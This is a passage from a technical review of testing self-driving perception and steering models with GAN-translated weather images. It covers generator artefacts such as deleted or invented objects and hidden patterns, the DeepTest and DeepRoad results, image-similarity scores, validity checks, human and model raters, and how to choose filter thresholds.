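These figures describe a perfect match between the collections, which real training rarely reaches. A patch-based discriminator also responds to how often pieces of trucks appear, not how many frames contain a truck, so it may encourage the generator to produce fragments, such as a lone tail light, more than whole vehicles.

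A GAN can spoil a test by adding or deleting objects. If an object detector correctly finds a truck that the generator added, the test counts a false detection, because the labels come from the source frame. If the generator deletes a labelled truck, the test counts a miss. Both are artefact failures, which are measured failures caused by a generator error rather than a weakness of the driving model. If the generator deletes a hard-to-see cyclist and the tester checks only the steering angle, the driving model may instead pass an easier test than the tester intended.

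Choosing target images with the same share of trucks removes this incentive, but a tester would also have to balance cyclists, traffic lights, trees and everything else. Equal shares also don't prevent the generator from moving a truck from one frame to another. Real snow probably keeps many cyclists at home, so training on a representative collection of snowy streets would reward the generator for deleting them.

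The effect occurs in driving images. In *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2020) translated scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto into the style of Cityscapes, a dataset of real street photographs. The game has more sky and Cityscapes has more trees, and the generators painted vegetation into the sky. *Unpaired Image Translation via Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2022) calls such changes semantic flipping and says that cycle consistency cannot always prevent them.

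Jia and colleagues added a loss that rewards the generator for treating slightly altered versions of an input alike. A labelling network then labelled 67.2% of pixels correctly in the translated game scenes, compared with 66.3% for CycleGAN. But the average overlap between its labels and the true areas was slightly lower, at 22.7% compared with 23.8%. The added loss worked much better for photographs made from label maps, so success on one translation task is weak evidence of success on another.

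Night scenes have a similar problem with lights. In *Bridging Day and Night*, Li, Tan and Tan (2026) found that recent translators still add tail lights and traffic signals to empty parts of the background. Real night images contain many bright lights, so an ordinary discriminator treats lights as part of the night style, which trains the generator to add them. Li and colleagues trained their discriminator to recognise objects as well, and penalised any that appeared outside the labelled boxes. They reported a 15.5% improvement in average precision for night-time detection, and 31.7% for hard classes such as traffic lights. Unlike the usual unpaired translators, their method needs labelled objects for training.

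### Information hidden in faint patterns

Cycle consistency is meant to stop a generator from discarding objects, since a second generator has to restore them when it reconstructs the original image. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that a CycleGAN trained on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps could get round this safeguard. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed plain grey there, but the second generator restored the dots exactly.

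The first generator had encoded the details as colour variations too faint for people to notice. When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast, patterns appeared in areas of the map that had looked empty. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 3 on the 256-step colour scale spoiled the reconstruction almost completely, as did saving the map as a compressed JPEG. The second generator was therefore using information that was not in the visible map.

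They also edited a tree into two different places in an aerial photograph and recorded the faint change in the generated map each time. When they added both changes to the original map, the second generator drew both trees.

In a road scene, a generator could similarly remove a pedestrian from the snowy image and encode the details in faint patterns, so that the pedestrian reappears when the image is translated back. The cycle loss would be low, but a driving model tested on the snowy image would have no visible pedestrian to detect. Chu and colleagues did not test road scenes, so how often this happens in them is unknown.

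"CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography" shows that a CycleGAN trained to turn aerial photographs into maps and back can hide details of the photograph in the map. The paper attributes this to a difference in information, because one map can correspond to many aerial photographs. Heavy snow creates a similar difference, since it covers lane markings that a second generator has to redraw when it turns the snowy image back into a clear one. The first generator can lower its cycle loss by hiding the markings in the snowy image or by leaving them visible through the snow. Visible markings would make the test easier than a real snowy road and could give false confidence in the driving model.

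### Invented and removed tumours

The clearest experiment on object frequencies comes from medicine. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) translated one type of brain scan into another in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*. They used 1,400 simulated images for training and 300 for testing. They varied the share of target training images with a tumour from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. For each share they trained a CycleGAN, a conditional GAN similar to pix2pix, and a network with only a pixel loss, 33 models in all.

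CycleGAN removed tumours from the scans of sick patients when no image in the target collection contained one, and added tumours to healthy brains when every target image did. Between these extremes, the share of translated scans with a detected tumour rose with the share of target images containing one. The source collection was always half healthy and half sick, so only the target collection could have caused the change.

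The conditional GAN was more stable, although its pixel errors still varied with the training mix. The pixel-loss network changed the diagnosis least, but it failed on tumours when its training images contained none. A paired translator for road scenes could similarly fail on a type of vehicle missing from its training pairs.

The comparison somewhat favours the paired methods, because their source and target images always had the same share of tumours, while CycleGAN's usually did not. A classifier that was right only 80% of the time judged the translated scans, so the intermediate results are less certain than the extremes, where the changes were visible in the examples. The experiment shows that the mix of training images can make a generator add or remove an important feature. A tester cannot use it to predict how many cars a snow generator will delete, because street scenes contain many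 objects, and how often they appear usually differs less between the source and target images.

Cohen and colleagues advise against using such images for diagnosis but do not object to using them as extra training data. Testing a driving model is closer to diagnosis than to training, because a single wrong image can cause a false report of failure or hide a real failure.

### Changes of appearance and changes of traffic

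GANs are best at changing colours and textures. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) finds them most effective for changing the weather or lighting in existing data, and less reliable for long scenes with several interacting road users. GANs make mistakes even when changing colours and textures. *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2024) lists missing objects, invented objects, wrong textures and colours that bleed into neighbouring areas.

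Even if a GAN added perfectly realistic snow to images of a sunny road, it would leave out much of what makes snow dangerous. The other cars would keep the speeds and distances their drivers chose in sunshine, and the tyres would grip as they did on the dry road. Generated images can therefore be used to test whether a driving model recognises a snowy street, but not whether it would brake early enough on one.

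*AtteConDA* (2026) reports that diffusion models, another kind of image generator, are now the dominant method for image translation. But many published driving tests still depend on GANs, and the best-known of them, DeepRoad, used an even simpler approach.

### DeepTest

In DeepTest, Tian and colleagues changed Udacity images in nine ways without using a GAN: brightness, contrast, shifting, scaling, shearing, rotation, blur, fog and rain. They added the fog and rain with Photoshop filters. They also combined changes, keeping combinations that activated parts of the network that earlier test images had not.

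Tian and colleagues tested Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, three steering predictors that had placed second, third and sixth in the Udacity competition. The table shows the failures when λ, which sets their tolerance, was 5. The last column gives the number of failures they judged harmless after looking at the images.

| Change | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total | Judged harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
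| Single simple changes | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 | 27 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 | 23 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 | 34 |
| Combined changes | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 | 46 |

The totals depend heavily on λ. As λ rose from 1 to 10, failures in rain fell from 6,133 to 63, and failures in fog from 9,018 to 2,801. Tian and colleagues convert steering angles between −25° and 25° to a scale from −1 to 1. If the mean squared errors they report use the same scale, then at λ = 5 Chauffeur can be wrong by up to √(5 × 0.06) × 25°, or about 14°, and the less accurate Epoch by up to about 18°.

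Nearly two thirds of the 6,339 failures come from Rambo in fog, so the total mostly reflects one model's response to one filter. Rambo failed only 27 times in rain, perhaps because its input is the difference between successive images, and a rain pattern that stayed the same from frame to frame would largely cancel out. If that is the reason, real rain could affect Rambo much more, because it changes between frames.

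The researchers counted only 130 failures, or 2%, as false positives. They judged whether the predicted steering was safe in the altered image, and they describe this review as subjective. It did not establish that real fog would cause the same prediction. They also acknowledge that real weather may not reproduce their images exactly.

Retraining Epoch on foggy and rainy images reduced its error in artificial fog from 0.18 to 0.10 and in artificial rain from 0.13 to 0.07. But the training and test images came from a random split of one recording, so the model trained on near-copies of the test images, with the same filters. The improvement is good evidence that Epoch can learn to cope with those filters on that drive, but weak evidence of how it would perform in fog elsewhere.

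### DeepRoad

Zhang and colleagues replaced the filters with UNIT. Their sunny images came from two Udacity recordings of motorway driving, with 15,212 and 5,614 frames. They took 1,000 snowy frames from one 29-minute YouTube video and 1,000 rainy frames from another that lasted 69 minutes. They skipped frames that looked too similar and removed rainy ones that showed the wipers. Liu and colleagues had trained UNIT's original street translators on 6,044 snowy and 28,915 rainy images from several cities and days.

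Because each kind of weather comes from a single drive, the discriminator cannot separate the weather from other features of the video, such as the camera, the road and the traffic. According to its title, the snow video was filmed in Greenville, North Carolina, at 7:00 on a January morning, which is around sunrise. Zhang and colleagues praise one generated snowy image with a dark sky and light in front of the car, although they list the Udacity recordings as sunny. If the generator learned to darken the sky as well as add snow, a change in steering could be a response to the darkness.

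They judged image quality by eye, comparing generated images with frames from the videos, and concluded that the main content, such as the shape of the trees and the road, was preserved. They did not count missing or invented objects or use outside raters.

Autumn and Chauffeur are two of the predictors from the open-loop comparisons, and Rwightman is another Udacity entry. The table shows how many pairs of original and generated images failed the metamorphic test at each tolerance.

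| Predictor | Weather | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | Snow | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Chauffeur | Snow | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Rwightman | Snow | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Autumn | Rain | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | Rain | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rwightman | Rain | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

If the researchers tested all 20,826 frames in both kinds of weather, then at the 10° tolerance Autumn failed on 56% of the snowy images and 25% of the rainy ones. Its failure count in rain is the same at every tolerance, so no pair of angles differed by between 10° and 40°. A predictor that gradually became less accurate would probably produce some differences in that range. The pattern looks more like a sudden breakdown or a processing error.

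Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn fails more often because it does not use earlier images, but they also describe it as first calculating optical flow, the apparent movement between successive images. UNIT translates each frame separately, so the snow on a tree may look different from one frame to the next. This flicker could create false movement and disrupt Autumn in a way that real snow on a tree would not. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

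### Whether the right steering stays the same in snow

DeepRoad assumes that the correct steering angle is about the same in snow as in sunshine. This is reasonable on a given curve, because the shape of the road largely determines the angle. But snow can hide the lane markings, and drivers may follow the tracks of other cars or keep away from snow piled at the roadside. They also need to slow down, and a steering test does not measure speed.

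Tian and colleagues define the steering angle as the angle of the front wheels. A car with 2.7 m between its axles needs an angle of less than 1° to follow a motorway curve with a radius of 200 m. An angle of 10° turns it in a radius of about 15 m, as at a street corner. If DeepRoad uses the same definition, no sensible change of path on a snowy motorway would explain a difference of 10°.

The angles could instead refer to the steering wheel, which turns roughly 15 times as far as the front wheels. A difference of 10° would then be less than 1° at the front wheels, a change that a careful driver might well make in snow. But 40° at the steering wheel would still put the car on a curve with a radius of about 60 m, far too tight for motorway speed. Under either reading, the counts at 40° indicate a wrong prediction on at least one image of each pair, provided that the generated road kept its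 shape.

Those counts show that the predictors can respond very differently to two images that the researchers regarded as the same road. Rwightman was more consistent than Autumn and Chauffeur at every tolerance, even though both had ranked higher in the Udacity competition, but consistency alone does not make it the safest of the three.

The counts do not give a failure rate for real snow. The frames come from two recordings, and Chauffeur bases each prediction on the previous 100 images, so a single difficult stretch of road can produce hundreds of failures. Zhang and colleagues had real snowy frames from YouTube but no matching steering angles, so they could not check whether the predictors also failed on those frames.

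## Checking that generated images keep their objects

DeepRoad did not count missing and invented objects by hand. Doing so takes too long for 20,000 images, so testers rely on automatic scores. Most of these scores measure how an image looks, and an image can still look right after the generator has removed a car.

### Realism, validity and an unchanged answer

An image is realistic if it looks like a photograph taken in the conditions the tester wants. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) call an image valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently say what it shows. They note that a digitally altered dog can look very unrealistic and still be recognisable as an animal. The third property, which they call label preservation, is that the correct answer for the source image is still correct for the new one.

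| Generated image | Realistic? | Valid? | Answer unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of "rain" over a dry street | No | Yes | Yes |
| Convincing snow, but a parked car has vanished | Yes | Yes | Not for an object detector |
| Convincing white-out that hides the whole road | Yes | No | Nobody can tell |

A generated test image is usable only if it is valid and the original image's correct answer still applies to it. Realism also matters, because a failure in realistic snow is more likely to recur in real snow.

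Whether a change to the image makes its original label wrong depends on the driving model's task. If a parked car vanishes, an object detector's labels are wrong, but the correct steering angle may be the same. If the generator moves a lane marking by half a metre, the original steering angle may be wrong even though every vehicle box is still right.

Checking whether a generated image still matches its original label can also take more expertise than checking whether the image is valid. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, worked with a company that tests a fault detector by adding artificial weather to photographs of power lines. Two trained raters could spot distorted images, but the company's experts had to check whether a cracked insulator still looked cracked.

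### Scores for whole sets of images

The cheapest scores compare a set of generated images with a set of real ones. For the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the tester runs both sets through Inception, a network trained to classify everyday photographs, and keeps the list of numbers that it computes for each image. FID then compares the averages and the spread of the two sets of lists:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

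Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages for the real and generated images, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, which describe how the numbers vary together. The kernel inception distance (KID) uses a similarity function k instead of averages and covariances:

KID = mean k(real, real) + mean k(generated, generated) − 2 × mean k(real, generated)

Lower is better for both scores. *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation* (2025) describes FID as a standard measure of visual realism for generated driving videos, but adds that recent studies call for measures of whether the objects are correct.

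Neither FID nor KID uses the source images. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 perfect snowy photographs, and a programming error then matches each one with the wrong source. Nearly every label would be wrong, but FID and KID would stay the same. If the real snowy images contain fewer trucks than the source images, a generator can even improve its score by deleting trucks, an incentive that GAN training also creates.

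### Pixel and structure scores

A second group of scores compares two images at a time. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE) between their pixels:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images, usually in small windows, and averages the results. Identical images have an SSIM of 1. For both scores, a higher value means the images are more alike.

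If the tester compares a generated snow image with its sunny source, even realistic snow lowers the score because it changes the picture. A real photograph of the same scene in snow is a better comparison, but such pairs are rare.

Even with a perfect pair, small objects barely affect the score, for the same reason they barely affect pix2pix's pixel loss. Suppose a generator paints over a pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 25 high in a 640 × 480 image, changing each of those pixels by 100 on the 0–255 scale. The MSE is about 8 and the PSNR is 39 decibels. If the generator keeps the pedestrian but darkens the whole image by 30, the MSE is 900 and the PSNR is 18.6 decibels, so the image without the pedestrian scores far better. SSIM has the same weakness, because the missing pedestrian affects only about 0.2% of its windows when they are 11 pixels wide.

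Newer work still relies on these measures. *Cam2Sim* (2026), which rebuilds recorded drives in a simulator, reports FID and KID for whole image sets, and PSNR and LPIPS for image pairs. LPIPS compares the features a trained network extracts from each image, so it is less sensitive than PSNR to harmless pixel changes. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) argues that such scores measure how similar two images look, not whether a perception model interprets them the same way.

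### Anomaly detectors based on autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. It rebuilds images poorly when they differ in kind from those it was trained on. A tester can therefore train one on the driving model's training images, run each generated image through it, and reject those with a large reconstruction error.

Riccio and Tonella compared two such validators. SelfOracle, which Tonella had earlier helped to design for driving systems, fits a curve to the errors on the training images and sets the threshold so that it would wrongly reject about 1% of them, or another chosen share. DAIV also needs images that certainly do not belong, such as photographs of objects when the task is reading house numbers, and picks the threshold that best separates them from the training images.

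The autoencoder measures how closely an image resembles its training data, which is the wrong property for weather tests. If it was trained on the same sunny recordings as the driving model, it may reject realistic images of snow. Adding real snowy images to its training data would help, but a street from which the generator has deleted a car would still resemble that data.

Riccio and Tonella compared the validators' judgments with those of 220 people. They ran five test generators on handwritten digits, house numbers and ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Every generator started from images of one class, the digit 5 or a pizza, and altered them until a classifier misclassified them. Two people either named what each resulting image showed or said that it did not belong. The researchers left out images on which the two disagreed about validity.

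The automatic validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people 78% of the time. But according to the paper's counts, people accepted 819 of the 914 images on which both raters agreed, so a validator that accepted every image would have agreed with them about 90% of the time.

The validators missed most of the 95 invalid images. DAIV rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29, but most of these were black-and-white house numbers from one generator, DeepJanus. DAIV rejected all 76 DeepJanus house numbers and SelfOracle rejected 75, although people could read 46 of them. Of the 65 invalid images that were not DeepJanus house numbers, DAIV rejected ten and SelfOracle none. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, probably because they had been trained on such varied photographs that they could rebuild almost any texture.

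### How often the correct answer changed

The raters' answers also showed whether a valid image still belonged to its original class. The table gives the share of valid images that did.

| Generator | Method | Digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Adds patches or changes the brightness | 92% | 79% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | Adds faint noise | 99% | 50% | 95% |
| Sinvad | Alters the code inside a generative network | 58% | 9% | 83% |
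| Feature Perturbations | Alters a GAN's internal features | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | Redraws the digit from curves | 93% | 9% | Not tested |

Sinvad's results show most clearly that a valid image may not keep its original digit. People accepted 90% of its generated images as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. If Sinvad turns a 5 into a 1 and the classifier answers "1", the tool reports a failure although the classifier is right. The generators searched for apparent failures, so these rates apply to reported failures, not to all the images such methods produce.

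Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues repeated the exercise with 364 raters in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024). They used the same search method with three kinds of image generator: a variational autoencoder (VAE), a GAN and a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise in steps. They didn't use automatic validators, because those don't check whether an image's label has changed. This table gives the share of reported failures that people judged both valid and still in the original class, calculated from their counts for the larger of two step sizes.

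| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36% | 44% | 14% |
| House numbers | 12% | 18% | 4% |
| Small photographs of animals and vehicles | 10% | 7% | 43% |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 64% | 27% | 53% |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 60% | 44% | 86% |

In 11 of the 15 combinations, fewer than half of the reported failures were usable. No type of generator was consistently best, and the VAE's high figures for teddy bears and pizzas are based on only 14 and 25 failures.

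Both studies tested image classifiers, not driving models, and their percentages do not apply to road scenes. A weather translator starts from a complete photograph and isn't designed to search for failures, so it may change the correct label less often. But a road scene has many objects, and losing any one of them can make a detector's labels wrong.

### Comparing segmentation maps

A tester can use a segmentation network, which labels each pixel of an image by class, to check whether a generated image keeps the objects in its source. Isola and colleagues used such networks to score pix2pix. The tester runs the source and generated images through the same network and compares the two label maps. If the source image already has exact labels, as in a simulator, the tester can use those instead of its label map, which avoids the network's errors on that image.

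The simplest measure is the share of pixels that have the same class in both maps. *Beyond Vehicle-Centric Data* (2026) reports this share for generated driving videos and real ones recorded at the same time. But the missing pedestrian from the earlier example lowers it by only 0.08 percentage points, because most pixels are road, buildings and sky. Intersection over union for a single class, the overlap measure that Poh and colleagues used for road maps, is more sensitive to a missing object.

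If the pedestrian was the only one in the scene, the overlap for pedestrians falls from 1 to 0. But the overlap can stay high when a small object disappears and a large one of the same class remains. With a nearby car of 12,000 pixels and a distant one of 300, losing the distant car lowers the overlap for cars only to 12,000 / 12,300, or about 0.98. A tester who cares about distant cars should therefore check each labelled object separately, for example by testing whether at least half of its pixels still have the right class.

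Segmentation maps also omit details that matter for driving. Many networks include lane markings in the road class, so a generator can erase the markings without changing the map. It can likewise turn a red traffic light green, because the light's class stays the same.

### Thirteen scores compared with driving-model errors

Lambertenghi and Stocco tested whether image scores predict how driving models respond to generated images. They used pix2pix and CycleGAN to make simulated images look like photographs, and saved each generator at about 10%, 50% and 90% of its training. This gave them six generators for each of two tasks.

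For vehicle detection, the researchers paired 1,064 KITTI photographs with their Virtual KITTI copies and ran the YOLOv3 detector on them. For lane keeping, they used DAVE-2, a steering predictor, with images from a one-sixteenth-scale car and its simulator. No suitable pairs existed for this task, so they matched 197 simulated and real frames by hand. All 197 show one indoor track, 11 m long and 52 cm wide.

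The researchers computed 13 existing scores, three for whole sets of images and ten for pairs of images. They compared these scores with the driving model's prediction error, confidence and attention error, each measured relative to the model's results on real images. Attention error measures whether the pixels that most influenced the model's output lay on vehicles or lanes.

The whole-set scores had correlations of up to 0.86, but each generator has only one FID or KID, so each correlation is calculated from about six points. With six points, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. Only 2 of the 18 correlations do, and neither is with prediction error.

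The other ten scores have a value for every image. Lambertenghi and Stocco also trained a segmentation network for each task and added two scores of their own, one covering all the network's classes and one covering only vehicles or road. For some of these scores, the table shows the range of correlations with prediction error over three stages of training. Error should fall as similarity rises, so the correlation should be negative for SSIM and PSNR, which measure similarity, and positive for the segmentation scores, which measure differences.

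| Score | Vehicles, CycleGAN | Vehicles, pix2pix | Lane keeping, CycleGAN | Lane keeping, pix2pix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | −0.03 to 0.06 | 0.18 to 0.26 | −0.39 to −0.28 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| PSNR | −0.09 to 0.08 | 0.30 to 0.35 | −0.45 to −0.33 | −0.12 to −0.08 |
| Segmentation, general network | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0.10 to 0.23 | 0.18 to 0.25 | −0.10 to 0.11 |
| Segmentation, all classes of the task | −0.09 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.26 | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.13 to 0.20 |
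| Segmentation, vehicles or road only | 0.15 to 0.33 | 0.49 to 0.57 | 0.35 to 0.44 | 0.31 to 0.42 |

Many of the correlations were close to zero, and some had the wrong sign. On pix2pix images, a higher PSNR was associated with larger detection errors, so choosing the images with the highest PSNR would have kept the worse ones. In lane keeping, PSNR's correlation had the right sign. Only the score for vehicles or road alone had a clear correlation in the right direction for every generator.

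Even this score is a weak filter for single images. Its correlation with detection error ranged from 0.15 to 0.57, so it accounted for about 2% to a third of the variation in that error. The lowest correlation was for the CycleGAN with the most training, the only generator whose detection errors did not differ significantly from those on real photographs. The score was therefore least informative about the images a tester would most want to use. In vehicle detection, the score's correlation with attention error also had the wrong sign, at −0.08 to −0.24.

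The lane-keeping results need particular caution because the frames may not be independent. If the 197 frames came from one lap, they would be about 6 cm apart. If the correlation between frames were 0.1, they would provide roughly as much information as ten independent frames, and a correlation below 0.63 could easily occur by chance. All the lane-keeping correlations in the table are below 0.63. The road class in this task also included the lane lines, so the score might not show whether a generator had erased them.

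### Combining several scores

Ghobari and colleagues checked 13 scores against human judgements of 6,493 altered power-line images, nearly half of which the raters had rejected. The best single score, which compares features from a trained network, had a correlation of 0.78 with validity. Visual information fidelity, which measures how much information two images share, had a correlation of 0.70. The correlation for the autoencoder's error was 0.02, possibly because the researchers had not adapted the autoencoder's design to these images.

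On a second dataset of tiny photographs, the correlations for the two best scores fell to 0.01 and 0.15. A threshold that works on one dataset may therefore be useless on another. Either way, a tester has to label some images from the actual test.

Ghobari and colleagues also used those labels to train a simple classifier on all 13 scores. They accepted its high-confidence predictions, sent a batch of the uncertain images to a person, retrained the classifier with the new labels, and repeated these steps. On the power-line images, this method reached 96% accuracy with people labelling 19.5% of the images, and 99% with people labelling 43%. On the tiny photographs, the same accuracies required people to label 49% and 82%.

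### Asking people

People can notice errors that no score measures, but only if the tester asks about them. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), 100 people rated how natural lane images looked, giving simulated images an average of 3.89 and real ones 3.98. This is good evidence of realism, but it does not show that the correct lane positions stayed the same.

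*CoLT-Drive* (2026) describes a more careful design. Five people rated 250 synthetic driving scenes mixed with 75 real ones, without knowing which were which, and scored realism and physical plausibility separately. Their scores for the real images show how strict they are. But to check for lost objects, raters also need to see the source image, because otherwise they can't tell that something, such as a cyclist, is missing.

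Raters also disagree. Cohen's kappa corrects their agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

After about three hours of training, Ghobari and colleagues' two raters agreed on about 87% of images. Their kappa was 0.69, which implies that they would have agreed on 58% by chance. The researchers discarded the images the raters disagreed on, about 13% of the total. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but the discarded images are probably the hardest, so it also makes an automatic check look better than it is.

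Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are a cheaper substitute. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) used three of them to check 40 clear-day driving scenes after six programs had added fog, rain, snow or darkness. The checks covered whether the added conditions looked real and whether the rest of the scene was unchanged.

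The judges' reasons for rejecting images differed between programs. For imgaug, which applies fixed filters, an unrealistic appearance was the only reason given in 97.5% of rejections. For the image editors from OpenAI and Qwen, altered content was the only reason in 74% and 67% of rejections. The judges rejected far fewer of the editors' images, so these cases make up about 11% of all verdicts on OpenAI's images and 3% on Qwen's, but a tester who checked only for realism would have missed them.

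The three judges agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.37 to 0.69. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted 99% of real bad-weather photographs but only 44% of the altered images. Ruck and colleagues did not compare the verdicts with human ones. They recommend using the judges' verdicts to rank methods rather than as absolute measures of quality.

Two studies of general image generation suggest how to choose and instruct such a judge. In *Order Is Not Layout* (2026), four candidate judges agreed with human labels to different degrees, with kappas from 0.47 to 0.81. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a judge's agreement with people on 117 questions rose from 68% to 92% when it had to base its answer on evidence in the image. A self-driving test could apply this by asking the judge to locate each labelled car instead of asking whether the scene looks the same.

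### Using one network to check images for another

Segmentation networks, autoencoders and vision-language models are neural networks, and they can fail on the same images as the driving model. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) runs the planner UniAD on generated scenes to confirm that the scenes contain vehicles and lane markings. If UniAD detects a car in the right place, the car is probably visible, but if it doesn't, the generator may have rendered the car badly or UniAD may have missed a clearly rendered one.

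Filtering out every image on which the checking network fails can make the driving model seem more reliable than it is. Suppose 1,000 night images are each labelled as containing one car. The generator has erased the car in 100 of them, and the driving model misses 90 of the 900 remaining cars, a true failure rate of 10%. Without a filter, the test also counts the 100 erased cars as misses, giving a failure rate of 19%. If the checking network rejects those 100 images, but also 50 that still contain a car, including 45 of the 90 on which the driving model fails, the test records 45 failures in 850 images. That is a failure rate of 5.3%, about half the true rate.

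The correlations that Lambertenghi and Stocco found are open to the same doubt. A segmentation score may correlate with detection error because the generator damaged the vehicles, or because dark and distant vehicles are hard for both the segmentation and detection networks. Only a person looking at the images can tell which cause is responsible.

*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) deliberately judges synthetic images relative to a fixed driving model, using paired KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2 images. It uses separate models for steering, drivable road and lane lines. This helps determine whether a model treats real and synthetic images alike, but it does not replace a check that the objects are present.

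A tester can reduce the problem by choosing a checking network with different training data and a different design from the driving model. Running the checking network on real images of the target conditions also helps. If it misses 20% of cars in real night photographs, a similar miss rate on generated night images is no evidence that the generator erased any cars.

### Choosing a threshold and auditing by hand

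The following procedure combines an automatic score with human checks. It works with any of the scores above, but an object-by-object segmentation check is the most sensible starting point for a detector.

1. Write down what must stay the same. For a detector this could be every labelled vehicle more than 25 pixels high, with none added. For a steering predictor it would be the road edges and lane markings.
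2. Draw a random sample of images from as many drives as possible. Show two people each source image beside its generated version, without the driving model's output, and have a third person settle disagreements.
3. Divide the sample into two halves by drive. Choose the threshold on one half and measure its errors on the other.
4. Apply the threshold to the whole test set, and send images close to it to a person.
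5. Audit a fresh random sample of the accepted images, again from many drives, and another of the rejected ones.

Suppose the first half of the sample has 150 images, of which people judge 120 good and 30 faulty. The tester tries three thresholds for the overlap score:

| Minimum overlap | Good images accepted | Faulty images accepted | Faulty share of accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 114 of 120 | 9 of 30 | 7.3% |
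| 0.7 | 105 of 120 | 4 of 30 | 3.7% |
| 0.8 | 84 of 120 | 1 of 30 | 1.2% |

The right threshold depends on how often the driving model fails. If it fails on 30% of accepted images and 3.7% of accepted images are faulty, the faulty images can explain only a small part of the failures. If it fails on 3%, faulty images could account for all the failures, and the tester needs the stricter threshold. That threshold rejects 30% of the good images, which may be the difficult ones.

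The audit in step 5 shows how much the tester can rely on the filter. If people find 6 faulty images among 200 accepted ones, the estimated fault rate is 3%, with a 95% interval of 1.4% to 6.4%, assuming the images are independent. If they find none, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5%.

A sample of the rejected images shows whether the filter removed good images on which the driving model fails. If the model fails on 10% of the good images the filter accepted but 40% of those it rejected, the failure rate measured on the accepted images is too low. The tester can correct it by averaging the two rates, weighted by the number of good images in each group, or at least report the failure rate with and without the filter.

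## Telling driving-model failures from generator errors

Some faulty images will get past any filter. A driving model is far more likely to fail on these than on good images, so even a small share of them can cause most of the failures in a test.

### How a few invalid images can dominate the result

Call an image valid if people can recognise it as a road scene and the expected output is still correct for it. The share of measured failures that are artefacts is then

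artefact share = (1 − v)f₂ / (v f₁ + (1 − v)f₂)

where v is the share of valid images, f₁ is the model's failure rate on valid images and f₂ is its failure rate on invalid ones.

Suppose a tester generates 10,000 images, of which 95% are valid, and the model fails on 2% of the valid images and 60% of the invalid ones. That makes 190 failures on the 9,500 valid images and 300 on the 500 invalid ones. Invalid images account for 61% of the 490 failures and raise the measured failure rate from 2% to 4.9%.

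A filter that removes 90% of the invalid images and 3% of the valid ones leaves 50 invalid and 9,215 valid images. The model fails on 30 of the invalid images and about 184 of the valid ones, so the artefact share drops to about 14% and the measured failure rate to 2.3%. This assumes that the filter is no more likely to remove valid images on which the model fails than other valid images.

The artefact share also depends on how good the driving model is. With the same unfiltered images, a model that fails on 20% of valid images has an artefact share of 14%, while one that fails on 0.2% has a share of 94%. A generator that was adequate for testing an early version of a driving model may therefore be useless for testing a much better one.

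### Why searching for failures finds invalid images

The example assumes that the tester generates images at random. Many test tools instead search for the images on which a model does worst. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, built such a tool, called DESIGNATE, by combining a simulator with a GAN. They used it to test DeepLabV3, a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes photographs:

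1. The simulator AirSim places a virtual car at some position and angle on a road, and produces a mask that gives the class of every pixel in view.
2. Pix2PixHD, a high-resolution version of pix2pix, turns the mask into an image that looks like a Cityscapes photograph.
3. DeepLabV3 labels the pixels of that image. The score is the intersection over union between the pixels it labels as car and the car pixels in the mask.
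4. A genetic algorithm keeps the positions with the lowest scores, as long as their images differ enough from earlier ones. It then alters and recombines these positions to make the next set.

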